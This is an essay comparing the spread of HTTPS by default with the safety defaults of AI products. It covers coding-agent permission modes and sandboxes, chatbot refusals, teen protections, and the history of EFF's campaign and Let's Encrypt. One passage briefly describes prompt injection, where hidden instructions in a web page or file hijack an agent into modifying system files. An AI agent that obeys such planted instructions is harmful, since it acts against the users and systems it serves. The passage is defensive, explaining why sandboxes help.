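# The move to HTTPS by default as a precedent for the safety defaults of AI products

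## Defaults, HTTPS and the safety settings of AI products

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. In 2010 most of the web still used plain HTTP. By 2026, after a long campaign by digital-rights advocates and browser makers, encryption was normal and a major browser had begun to ask users before opening an unencrypted page. Companies that build AI products now decide what those products do by default, such as whether a program that writes code may delete files without asking, or whether a chatbot answers a fourteen-year-old as it would an adult. The move to HTTPS is a possible precedent for those decisions. How good a precedent it is depends partly on how defaults work and partly on what the safe setting protects in each case.

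### How well defaults hold

A default is the setting a product has when nobody has changed it. A protection is opt-in if the user must turn it on, and opt-out if it is on until the user turns it off. People also use these terms for settings that are not protections, such as a newsletter subscription or the reports a browser sends to its maker.

Those browser reports also show how much a default can matter. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, used statistics from Firefox and Chrome to estimate how much browsing was encrypted in early 2017. The release version of Firefox sent usage reports only if the user had opted in, and 0.7% of users had. Chrome sent them unless the user opted out, and a "much larger fraction" took part, enough to provide data on billions of page loads. The paper gives no percentage for Chrome, and the two browsers attract different people,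 so the comparison falls short of an experiment. Still, a difference in users' preferences is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Experiments isolate the effect of a default better. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, recounts a well-known experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. The donation default therefore raised the rate very little, and nearly all of the difference between the two defaults came from the non-donation default lowering it.

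*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which is medium-sized by convention. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, opt-out raised uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points.

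The results behind that average varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two showed the opposite effect. About 98% of the variation between studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as what they already had.

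The main criticism concerns publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none. It grew out of a dispute over nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options open. A large 2022 meta-analysis estimated the average effect of nudges at d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between an average effect and none. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, that estimate was 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect.

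Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that a near-zero average is not evidence that nudges do nothing. The correction for publication bias assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the observed estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero fits only if many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few big ones, would produce the same pattern of estimates with few unpublished results. It is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

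One of Jachimowicz and colleagues' own checks for bias had suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. So the 27 points are a poor forecast for any particular setting, but the case that some defaults have large effects is still fairly strong despite the criticism.

These results may also carry over poorly to software because some software defaults take repeated effort to keep. Someone enrolled in a pension by default stays enrolled by doing nothing, but someone whose AI product asks permission before every command has to respond each time, and switching the default off takes less effort. Research on one-off choices is therefore weak evidence of how long people will keep a default that repeatedly irritates them.

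### What HTTPS does on a café network

Suppose a customer in a café joins the Wi-Fi and opens a page about a medicine on a pharmacy's website. Over HTTP, the request and the page cross the café's network as plain text. Whoever runs the router, and often another customer with the right software, can read the page the customer requests and anything the customer types into a form. An eavesdropper can also copy the cookie that keeps the customer logged in and use it to enter the account. Worse, whoever controls the connection can alter the page on its way, adding advertisements or swapping a download for a malicious one, and the browser cannot detect the change.

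Over HTTPS, the pharmacy's server must first present a certificate, a signed file that lets the browser check it has reached the right website. A certificate authority signs the file, and every browser relies on a built-in list of authorities it trusts to do this. The browser checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate names the pharmacy's site and that it has not expired. The server must also prove that it holds the secret key that matches the certificate. The browser and server then agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything that follows. An eavesdropper can no longer read the page, and any tampering breaks the connection. If someone at the next table sets up a copy of the pharmacy's site, they won't have a valid certificate for the pharmacy's name, so the browser will show a warning instead of the page.

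Even with HTTPS, a network attacker may see the name of the server and the lengths of the encrypted messages, as Felt and colleagues point out. An eavesdropper in the café could learn that the customer visited the pharmacy's website, and could sometimes guess which page from its size.

HTTPS also protects only the connection. It does not protect against malware on the customer's laptop, careless handling of data by the pharmacy, or code that an attacker has planted in the pharmacy's pages. A fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate for its own name. HTTPS depends, too, on certificate authorities not issuing certificates to the wrong people.

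Defaults matter so much here because an attacker can interfere before encryption starts. If the customer types the pharmacy's name without "https" in front, the browser may send its first request over plain HTTP. Felt and colleagues count a site as HTTPS "by default" when its server redirects such requests to the encrypted address. But an attacker in the café can intercept that first request and keep the customer on HTTP from then on, which is called SSL stripping. The website's default cannot fully prevent this, so the browser's default also has to be to try HTTPS first and not fall back to HTTP without warning the customer.

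### Safety defaults in AI products

AI products have various defaults that affect safety, rather than a single counterpart to the encrypted connection. The AI developer, which trains the model and builds products on it, controls some of these defaults. Business customers, which buy the product for their staff or build on the model, control others, and individual users control the rest.

The clearest cases are in coding agents, AI products that edit files and run commands on a user's computer to complete a software task. A coding agent's permission mode determines which actions the agent can take without showing the user an approval prompt. The AI developer Anthropic describes the modes of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Choose a permission mode*. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second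 AI model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. In bypass mode, Claude Code runs nearly everything without approval, and Anthropic recommends this mode only on isolated machines. Manual mode is still named "default" in the configuration file, which is confusing because an ordinary terminal session in current versions starts in auto mode.

The developer picks that starting mode, and the user can change it during a session with a keystroke. A business customer can narrow the user's choice. Anthropic, for example, lets administrators block both bypass mode and auto mode. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a similar lock for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, whose prompt-skipping setting is nicknamed "yolo mode".

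Limits on network and file access restrict what a command can reach, whether or not anyone approved it. The usual tool is a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. A sandbox helps protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to follow. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives the example of a hijacked agent that tries to modify sensitive system files, which a limit on file access would prevent.

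Two similar coding agents have opposite sandbox defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 Codex ran on the user's machine inside a sandbox, with the network off and writing confined, in most cases, to the current project folder. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation, and even then it covers only shell commands, not the built-in tools for reading and editing files. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it, though a separate setting makes the program quit instead. This is close to the browser's problem in the café, which is what to do when a protection that is nominally on fails.

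Users can loosen these limits in either product, and loosening one sometimes loosens another. Codex normally searches a stored index of web results to reduce exposure to hostile live pages, but selecting full access also turns on live search by default.

Business customers can stop their staff from overriding the limits. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which staff cannot override, from managed defaults, which staff can change, though their changes last only until Codex next starts. Codex downloads some requirements from OpenAI's servers. If the download fails and no valid copy is stored on the machine, Codex runs without them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an organisation's settings override the user's own, with a few security exceptions in which a stricter choice by the user still applies.

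Chatbots rely more on filters and refusals. A filter is separate software that screens a model's inputs or outputs, while a refusal comes from the model itself. Some AI developers let business customers, but generally not ordinary chatbot users, adjust how strict the filters are. For refusals, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's written framework for model behavior, which contains hard rules and defaults. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A default is the model's "best guess" at what people want when they have not said. A user who asks for a mocking roast should usually get one, despite a default against abuse. Some defaults are meant to be harder to change than others. Tone can shift as a conversation develops, but a departure from truthfulness or objectivity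 requires an explicit instruction.

Another default determines whether the developer may use people's conversations to train later models. Consumer chatbots commonly let users turn this on or off, while for business customers it is usually set in the contract. As with Chrome's usage reports, the company that chooses the default also gains from the data.

Protections for minors give the user the least control. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, layered on top of the framework's hard rules. OpenAI sets these principles, and a teenager is not supposed to be able to override them in conversation. They help only if the product identifies the user as a teenager, even if only by an estimate. Anyone whose age is uncertain gets the default for unknown users.

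### Switches and trained behaviour

Some of these defaults are switches, and others are behaviors a model has learned. Calling both "safety settings" makes the difference easy to miss. When network access is off in Codex, the operating system blocks the connection regardless of what the model tries to do. An administrator can inspect the setting, test it and lock it. Similarly, a browser checks certificates with a fixed procedure that gives the same result every time.

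A model's refusal is a trained tendency, so a published default for it is closer to a target than to a setting. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the written framework, and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a change in the text or teach something that conflicts with it, and no training process covers every situation in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. To change such behaviour, the developer generally has to retrain the model or add instructions and filters around it, then test whether the change worked.

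The switch for auto mode in Claude Code is completely reliable, but what the mode permits once it is on depends on a trained classifier, which can be wrong. Counting the users who keep such a default would not show how much protection they get from it.

### Who sets a default, who pays and who benefits

Whether a safe default is adopted, and whether it lasts, depends a good deal on who sets it, who benefits from it, and who bears the burden, which can be money, time, annoyance or lost revenue. For encrypted browsing, websites and browser makers set the defaults, website operators bore most of the burden of certificates and engineering work, and people browsing on networks such as café Wi-Fi got most of the benefit. When a coding agent ships with its network access off, the developer sets the default and the user has to deal with interruptions. The user also benefits, as do strangers whose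 systems the agent might otherwise have damaged. When a chatbot ships with training on conversations switched off, users benefit, and the developer that sets the default gives up data it could have used to improve its next model.

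## The campaign to encrypt the web, and how much it explains

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, dates its campaign to encrypt the whole web from 2010 (EFF, 2021). It launched its browser add-on that year and its scorecard for internet companies in 2013. Short accounts of HTTPS often credit its spread to EFF's campaign, with support from browser makers, but misleadingly date the campaign to 2016.

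In 2016, at least by some measures, most of the pages that people opened in Firefox and Chrome came over HTTPS for the first time. The EFF, which ran the campaign, did not attribute this to campaigning alone. Its long list of reasons included news about surveillance, faster web servers, pressure from browsers and governments, and Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates (EFF, 2016). Several big hosting companies also turned on HTTPS for their customers' sites.

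### HTTPS Everywhere

On 18 June 2010, EFF and the Tor Project, a nonprofit that develops software for anonymous browsing, released a test version of HTTPS Everywhere, a Firefox add-on. Linux Journal's *EFF delivers HTTPS Not Quite Everywhere* pointed out at the time that the name was a bit misleading, because the add-on worked only on certain sites. Google had recently launched an encrypted version of its search page. According to EFF, the developers wanted every search from their own browsers to use it, and found that they could make their browsers use encryption on other sites too.

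Many websites then had an encrypted version that visitors rarely reached. Changing "http" to "https" in the address often failed, because the encrypted pages were at a different address or covered only part of the site. The HTTPS Everywhere add-on therefore included a set of rules for each site, which listed the addresses it applied to, a pattern to look for and a replacement. One example in EFF's *HTTPS Everywhere Atlas*, a public catalogue of the rules, matches "http" addresses, with or without "www", at three small campaign sites. The add-on replaced that part of the address with "https" and the site name without "www", and left the rest unchanged. Notes in the same file record exceptions that somebody had to find by hand, such as a site whose encrypted version failed unless the address included "www".

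According to the Tor Project's *HTTPS Everywhere Firefox addon helps you encrypt web traffic*, Google's search page and Wikipedia needed more complicated rules, with exceptions. The announcement also criticises rival add-ons that redirected the user only after the browser had begun to fetch the page, when many requests had already gone out unencrypted. HTTPS Everywhere instead rewrote the request itself. For the sites on its list, this closed the gap that SSL stripping exploits.

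The HTTPS Everywhere browser extension could not protect connections to sites that did not support HTTPS. Version 1.0, released in August 2011, had rules for more than 1,000 sites. EFF (2011) said that it protected people who searched with Google or DuckDuckGo but not those who used Bing or Yahoo, which did not support HTTPS. On the day of the release, *New Scientist* reported that a company called Paxfire was intercepting and altering search traffic on several American internet providers' networks, so the lack of protection was a practical problem.

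Even a site on the list could leak a user's identifying cookie. In *Show Me Your Cookie And I Will Tell You Who You Are* (2011), Toubiana and Verdot described one that the browser sent with every request to any Google service. An eavesdropper could collect it from any of those services that lacked HTTPS, as Google Alerts did. They also noted that somebody had to maintain the list, and that some services that offered HTTPS had no rule yet.

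HTTPS Everywhere was opt-in, which further limited its reach. EFF reported "millions" of downloads by August 2011, but in early 2012 it gave a more cautious figure of over a million installations. Neither number shows how many people kept using the add-on. The browser Brave also used the add-on's rules for years to redirect its own users, most of whom had presumably never heard of HTTPS Everywhere.

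EFF retired the add-on at the start of 2023 because browsers had taken over its job. When Chrome gained its own HTTPS-only option, EFF (2021) wrote that the goal had always been for the add-on to become redundant. It also gave three practical reasons. In April 2021 the project had begun using a list from the search company DuckDuckGo, which covered more sites than its own. Fewer websites kept their encrypted pages at a separate address, so hand-written rules were much less useful. A planned change to Chrome would also limit the number of rules an extension could have.

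HTTPS Everywhere did not make any website offer HTTPS, and scans of websites don't detect its use because they test only the server. Any effect it had on adoption must therefore have been indirect. It may have shown operators that many visitors could use their encrypted pages without trouble, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Grades and pledges

The campaign also used tools aimed at the companies. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA was tapping the cables between the data centres of companies such as Google and Yahoo. That November, EFF published a scorecard of 18 large internet companies.

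EFF's *Encrypt The Web Report* graded each company on five practices. Two were HTTPS and HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), by which a website tells browsers to refuse plain HTTP on later visits. A third was forward secrecy, which keeps recorded traffic unreadable even if someone later steals the server's key. The others were encrypting the links between data centres and encrypting email passing between providers. Kurt Opsahl, a lawyer at EFF, told Threatpost that companies might want to do more once they saw others getting good reports.

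The number of companies with full marks rose from four to eight by April 2014, according to running updates to EFF (2013). The rise was quick, but the marks were generous. EFF gave credit for concrete plans as well as finished work, and relied partly on what companies said about themselves. Some companies never replied. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon stayed "undetermined" on three of the five practices, including HTTPS. Google and Yahoo also had a more pressing reason than EFF's marks to encrypt the links between their data centres.

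Reset the Net, a coalition that included EFF, tried public pledges instead. It held a day of action on 5 June 2014, the first anniversary of the Snowden stories, and asked websites to promise HTTPS, HSTS and forward secrecy within the year. Fight for the Future, the advocacy group behind the campaign, listed the responses in *Internet’s largest sites join activists to Reset the Net* (2014). Many participants offered publicity rather than changes to their own sites. For instance, Reddit gave free advertising to privacy tools, and the domain seller Namecheap sold certificates at a discount and passed on part of the proceeds. The more substantial promises on web encryption came from the blog hosts WordPress.com and Tumblr and the blog Boing Boing, which all said they would make HTTPS the default.

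It is possible to follow up those three:

- Tumblr had told EFF in November 2013 that it planned to move to HTTPS, and in March 2014 that it would make HTTPS the default within several months. Its pledge in June mostly restated a plan it already had.
- WordPress.com's owner, Automattic, promised to serve every blog with a wordpress.com address only over HTTPS by the end of 2014. EFF later named both WordPress.com and Tumblr among the hosts whose move to default HTTPS drove growth in 2016, so some of the work seems to have come well after the deadline.
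- Boing Boing had still not switched two and a half years later. Boing Boing's *Freedom of the Press releases an automated, self-updating report card grading news-sites* (2016) admits as much. In the forum below the article, a reply on Boing Boing's behalf explained that the site would switch that day if it could, but that the advertising market that paid for it did not yet allow this.

Boing Boing's editors clearly wanted the safe default and had publicly promised it, but they put it off while it threatened their income. Their situation is the closest in the campaign to that of an AI developer that would lose money by adopting a safe default.

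The article was about Secure the News, a tracker just launched by Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that supports journalists. The tracker scanned each news site once a day and graded it from A to F on whether it offered HTTPS, whether it used HTTPS by default, and how well it had set up HSTS. A site could also have the tracker show its commitment to switch to HTTPS within six months. At the launch in December 2016, 75 of the 104 sites got a D or an F.

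Five years after launching its tracker, Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that 98% of the 135 sites it then tracked used HTTPS by default, up from 13% at the launch. The foundation had earlier reported a rise from 22% to nearly 60% in under 18 months. The list of sites changed between the two reports, which may explain the different starting figures. Both reports show a large increase, though the foundation calls the tracker "only one factor".

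Its best evidence is a set of anecdotes. Technical staff at large news organisations wrote to thank the foundation, because a bad grade had helped them persuade their bosses to pay for the switch. One administrator complained that his employer's grade was too high and asked for a failing one to show management. The *New York Times* and other outlets mentioned the tracker when they announced that they had moved to HTTPS.

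The timing gives less support to the idea that the tracker caused the change. EFF listed nine news sites that had moved to HTTPS in some form by early 2017. Four of them, including *Wired* and the *Guardian*, moved before the tracker existed, and the other five moved in January 2017, within weeks of its launch. News sites have years of archived pages with images, scripts and videos from other companies' servers that must also work over HTTPS, so a newspaper that switched in January had very likely started before December. The tracker may have had more influence on sites that switched later, but that would be hard to show without a similar group of sites that nobody graded.

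EFF credited measurement for the progress of both news sites and US government sites, which had their own public dashboard. But the government sites had also been ordered to switch, so they are a poor test of what a scorecard can do alone.

These scorecards had the advantage that anyone could test a website's default from outside in a few seconds, with free software that the US government had published. A similar scorecard for AI products could cover whether a coding agent ships with its sandbox on, but grading a trained refusal would be much harder.

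### How fast adoption rose

Besides the browser reports, Felt and colleagues used scans of websites to measure what site operators had done. Google's indexing software checked a list of 100 top non-Google sites every week. In the year to February 2017, the share of those sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. The share that offered it at all rose less, from 39% to 54%. Much of the progress came from sites that already had HTTPS and made it the default.

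Smaller sites were far behind. A Mozilla tool scanned about a million websites listed by Alexa, a traffic-measurement company. The share using HTTPS by default rose from 5% in April 2016 to 10% in February 2017, while the share offering it at all rose from 30% to 40%. The paper later says that default support "doubled to 17%". That looks like a mistake, since 17% is not double 5% and the paper's results give 10% in two places.

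The encrypted share of people's browsing depends heavily on how one counts. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each search on Google and read the same nine results, none of which uses HTTPS. The first opens every result in a new tab, so one of ten page loads is encrypted. The second returns to the Google page after each result, so about half of the page loads are encrypted. Counting movements within a page, such as clicking from one friend's profile to another on Facebook, added about 20 percentage points to the HTTPS share in desktop Chrome. This is why EFF's claim about 2016 needs the words "by some measures".

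HTTPS adoption also differed greatly between countries. The table shows February 2017 figures from Felt and colleagues. The first column counts page loads in Chrome on Windows, excluding navigation within a page, and the other two describe the 100 most popular sites in each country.

| Country | Page loads over HTTPS | Top sites offering HTTPS | Top sites using it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 81% | 18% |
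| India | 58% | 68% | 16% |
| Germany | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| Japan | 36% | 57% | 19% |
| South Korea | 29% | 75% | 14% |

Japan's popular sites were about as likely as America's to use HTTPS by default, yet people in Japan loaded far fewer encrypted pages. The likely reason is that the site comparison gives equal weight to all 100 sites on a country's list, while users spend much of their time on the first few. Felt and colleagues did not know why usage in Japan and South Korea was so low, and suggested that culture, old infrastructure or law might be involved. Let's Encrypt and the new browser warnings were global, but by early 2017 they had evidently not been enough to produce high HTTPS use everywhere.

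Google's figures cover the longest period. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 30% and 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the operating system, and between 95% and 99% around 2020. Progress then largely stopped. The biggest remaining source of unencrypted visits is private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are still hard to get. Firefox's numbers have been lower. EFF's review of 2023 cited over 80% from Firefox and 95% from Google.

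### What caused the rise

A few giant sites account for a large part of the early growth. *You, the Web and Your Device* (Vassio, Drago and colleagues, 2018) analysed the web traffic of about 25,000 households at a European internet provider between July 2013 and June 2016. The share of websites visited by these households that used HTTPS for at least some of their traffic rose from about 4% to about 13%, while the encrypted share of the data the households downloaded rose from under 10% to about 45%.

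Google and Facebook supplied around 65% of that encrypted data, or nearly 30% of everything the households downloaded from the web. Counting by volume gives extra weight to video, and YouTube's switch to HTTPS in 2014 is clearly visible in the data. But Felt and colleagues also concluded from browser data that a small number of sites drove the growth in encrypted browsing on desktop.

So explaining the early years mostly means explaining why perhaps twenty companies changed their defaults. Some did so too early for the scorecards to have played any part. Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, five months before the HTTPS Everywhere add-on came out. Facebook and Google Search were already finishing their switch in the second half of 2013, when EFF published its first grades. EFF says its members had been pressing technology companies since 2010, which may have helped. Google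 also influenced the campaign, since its encrypted search inspired HTTPS Everywhere.

Many observers see news of surveillance as the main reason for the spread of HTTPS. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *No domain left behind*, describe an "encryption rush" after the NSA revelations. *Using Transit Encryption by Default*, from the American think tank New America, argues that the loss of trust among customers abroad forced Google's competitors to follow it in encrypting by default, and that Let's Encrypt then made the later pace of adoption possible. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Microsoft announced a plan to encrypt all its services in December 2013, and Yahoo made HTTPS the default for its email service the next month.

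Several events in 2014 could have contributed to the growth of 2015. EFF (2014) looked back on a year that included Reset the Net in June, Google's announcement in August that its search results would favour encrypted sites, free HTTPS from the web-services company CloudFlare in September, and the unveiling of Let's Encrypt soon after. The scorecard could also have contributed, since ticks were still being added to it.

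The data start too late to compare growth before and after each event. Google's published series begins in 2015, the Chrome figures in Felt and colleagues' paper in July 2014, and Vassio and colleagues' records in July 2013, a month after the first Snowden stories. None covers the years before EFF's campaign. Felt and colleagues also cite an older set of scans, in which the number of top-million websites with certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013. Some growth was therefore under way before Let's Encrypt existed, and probably before the leaks.

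Felt and colleagues attribute the rise among top sites to public demand and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS, and the rise among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. They don't mention EFF's grades or pledges. They knew the field well, but their explanations are judgements, since a scan records only that a site has switched, not why. They also worked for Google, Mozilla and Cisco, which had all promoted or sponsored the move to HTTPS, so it is not surprising that they saw the growth as a sign that such efforts were succeeding. Years of campaigning may also have contributed to the public demand, though nobody seems to have measured that.

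No published study appears to isolate the campaign's effect, and any estimate would depend on what counts as part of the campaign. EFF founded Let's Encrypt with Mozilla and the University of Michigan, and it wrote Certbot, a program that fetches and installs the free certificates. If both count as part of the campaign, free certificates are not really a rival explanation, and EFF deserves a good deal of credit for the spread of HTTPS among small sites. The evidence that persuasion alone had an effect is much weaker. The best of it comes from technical staff who welcomed a failing grade, but they already wanted HTTPS.

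## How free certificates and web hosts removed the cost

EFF's scorecard and the pledges targeted companies with engineers and a public reputation. The owners of most websites have neither, and their main obstacle to HTTPS was the money and time it took.

### What HTTPS cost a website before 2015

In mid-2015 the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one website name. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, such as shop.example.com and blog.example.com, averaged $766. These figures come from *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues about the free certificate authority of that name, which they built.

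*Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) gives a price range of about $5 to $1,000 for certificates. From 2011, a company called StartCom issued free ones to non-commercial sites. But StartCom charged to cancel a certificate, which many sites had to do in 2014 because of a software flaw called Heartbleed. Some prices also discouraged better security. Symantec, for example, charged $597 a year more for a certificate that used a newer type of key.

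The work of getting and installing a certificate probably put off as many site owners as the price did. An operator had to generate a secret key, send a request, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait for days, and then edit the server's configuration with commands that few people understood. Even when the certificate arrived at once, installing it often took more than an hour. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

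The operator had to repeat most of this every year or so, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them. Visitors to a site with a lapsed certificate get a browser warning. Sites that stayed on HTTP didn't risk this warning, so an owner who adopted HTTPS but forgot to renew the certificate could end up worse off than one who had never switched.

Operators also worried about server load, since encryption takes computing power. By the time Let's Encrypt opened, this concern was mostly out of date, and Aas and colleagues call the overhead negligible in typical applications. Some hosting companies still charged for the overhead. Amazon, for example, billed slightly more for an HTTPS connection than an HTTP one.

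Mixed content, where an encrypted page loads an image, script or advertisement over plain HTTP, was a more serious problem. Browsers respond by removing the sign that the page is secure or by blocking the unencrypted part, which can break the page. The Intercept (2014) explained that a site whose advertising network did not support encryption had to change networks before it could switch to HTTPS. Much the same problem held up Boing Boing.

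Larger publishers also faced delays. *The New York Times* challenged other news sites in 2014 to move to HTTPS by the end of 2015, but missed that date itself by about a year. Publishers also worried that giving every page a new address would make them lose their place in search results. Google's promise to favour encrypted sites gave them some reason to expect the opposite.

### A certificate authority run by software

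Let's Encrypt began as two projects. In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and EFF was designing a way to issue certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla was planning a free certificate authority. They combined their projects in May 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the joint effort. ISRG (2025) names Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust as the five sponsors that got it started.

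IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt with its own signature, so nearly every browser trusted the new certificates from the first day. Otherwise, Let's Encrypt would have had to wait years for browser makers to accept it and for the change to reach everyone's devices, or buy an existing authority's place on the browsers' trusted lists. The founders estimated that buying a place would cost $1 million to $8 million.

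Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015. A website gets a certificate from it as follows:

1. A program on the website's server registers by sending Let's Encrypt a public key, and signs its later messages with the matching secret key.
2. The program orders a certificate and lists the website names it should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string for each name. The program usually puts the string in a file at a set address on the site. Alternatively, it can add the string to the domain's records in DNS, the internet's directory of names.
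4. Let's Encrypt looks for the string. Finding it shows that whoever placed the order controls the site or its DNS records.
5. The program sends the public key that the site will use for HTTPS, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate.
6. Before the certificate expires, the program orders another one.

Nobody at Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate by hand. This removes one source of mistakes, but the automatic checks can have flaws. In early 2018 a researcher, Franz Rosén, found that one type of check did not prove control of a domain at some hosting companies, because they let customers upload certificates for domains that belonged to other people. Let's Encrypt disabled that check immediately and eventually replaced it. An attacker might also divert a check to another server, so Let's Encrypt repeats it from several places on the internet.

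Earlier certificate authorities had offered free certificates or some automation, but Aas and colleagues argue that the two depend on each other. An organisation that gives away millions of certificates cannot pay staff to check every application. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, 83% of which came from corporate sponsors, and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. Free certificates can also renew for years without attention, because an expired credit card cannot stop the renewal.

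Let's Encrypt also made its certificates valid for only 90 days, partly to push operators to automate renewal. This seems to have worked, as only 2.9% of renewals in its 2019 data came after the old certificate had expired. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) found that 60% of less-visited sites renewing in late 2017 did so late. The two groups of sites differ, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

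The Let's Encrypt team developed the first program for obtaining these certificates. In March 2016 the project decided to hand it over to EFF, which renamed it Certbot. Certbot fetches the certificate, edits the configuration of common server software such as Apache and Nginx, and undoes its changes if a test fails. In the winter of 2018–19 about half of the internet addresses that requested certificates were running Certbot, but they accounted for only 16% of the certificates. Most of its users apparently ran a single server.

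Let's Encrypt grew from about 240,000 active certificates at the start of 2016 to more than 20 million at the end (Aas, *Let's Encrypt 2016 In Review*). By November 2026 it served over 750 million websites (Newsroom America, *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years*, 2026). Certbot's part was much smaller, at nearly 50 million domains in December 2026 (Portnoy and Warren, *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, 2026).

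### How hosts switched their customers

Most of the growth came from hosting companies, which run websites for other people. A host controls the server, so it can answer the challenge, install the certificate and redirect visitors to the encrypted address without the customer doing anything. Before Let's Encrypt, many hosts either gave customers no way to turn on HTTPS or told them to buy and upload a certificate themselves.

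Price had been a barrier for the hosts. A blog host can cover every address under its own domain with one wildcard certificate, but each customer who uses a different domain needs another certificate. At $69, the lowest 2015 price among the five big sellers, certificates for a million such customers would have cost $69 million a year before any bulk discount.

Aertsen and colleagues found that in January 2016, a month after Let's Encrypt opened, about 64% of the domains with its certificates were hosted by Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com. By September, Automattic had 22%, the French host OVH 19% and the shop platform Shopify 6%, so three companies' decisions accounted for 47% of all the domains that Let's Encrypt had certified.

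When a web host such as Squarespace requested certificates for its customers' sites, few people had to act. In December 2018 and January 2019, Squarespace requested 5.1 million certificates using fewer than 50 internet addresses, while Certbot users requested 9.4 million using about 1.5 million addresses. By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services.

The largest hosts that issued certificates automatically to all their customers accounted for only 34% of the domain names Let's Encrypt covered. Many of the rest were at big hosts such as Amazon, where customers had chosen to use Let's Encrypt rather than receiving it by default.

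Web hosts could also make HTTPS the default without Let's Encrypt. Cloudflare, whose servers pass traffic between a website and its visitors, offered free HTTPS before Let's Encrypt opened, and in 2016 it was using certificates from Comodo, a commercial authority. Several certificate sellers responded to Let's Encrypt by advertising their paid certificates as safer, and Comodo tried to register "Let's Encrypt" as its own trademark.

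### Which sites benefited

Mirian and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites in August 2017 and found that about 60% of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the 990,000 less-visited ones. They also opened accounts with eight hosting companies, as ordinary customers would, to see how hard it was to get HTTPS. The table combines the two sets of results for less-visited sites.

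| Where the site ran | Share with HTTPS | How a customer got it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 80.6% | Free and automatic |
| Google | 59.2% | Free, and automatic on some services |
| Digital Ocean | 50.7% | Customer set it up |
| OVH | 49.2% | Free, and automatic for new sites |
| Hetzner | 42.8% | Free on request |
| Site's own servers | 25.4% | Operator set it up |
| GoDaddy | 23.8% | Mostly for a fee |

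The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that price and automation matter, but the middle fits less well. Digital Ocean rents out bare virtual machines and left HTTPS entirely to the customer, yet its sites did slightly better than those at OVH. Its customers probably had more technical skill, and OVH's older sites may have lagged behind its new ones. Since different people choose different hosts, the table can't show how much of each figure was due to the host.

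The same study also provides stronger evidence for automatic HTTPS. Certbot, a free but opt-in tool, could set up HTTPS on Apache and Nginx, which together ran more than half of the sites. But whether Certbot supported a site's software was almost no help in predicting whether the site had HTTPS, and the site's age was not much help either. Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the 20 biggest hosts had moved all their customers to HTTPS, support among less-visited sites would have reached 69%.

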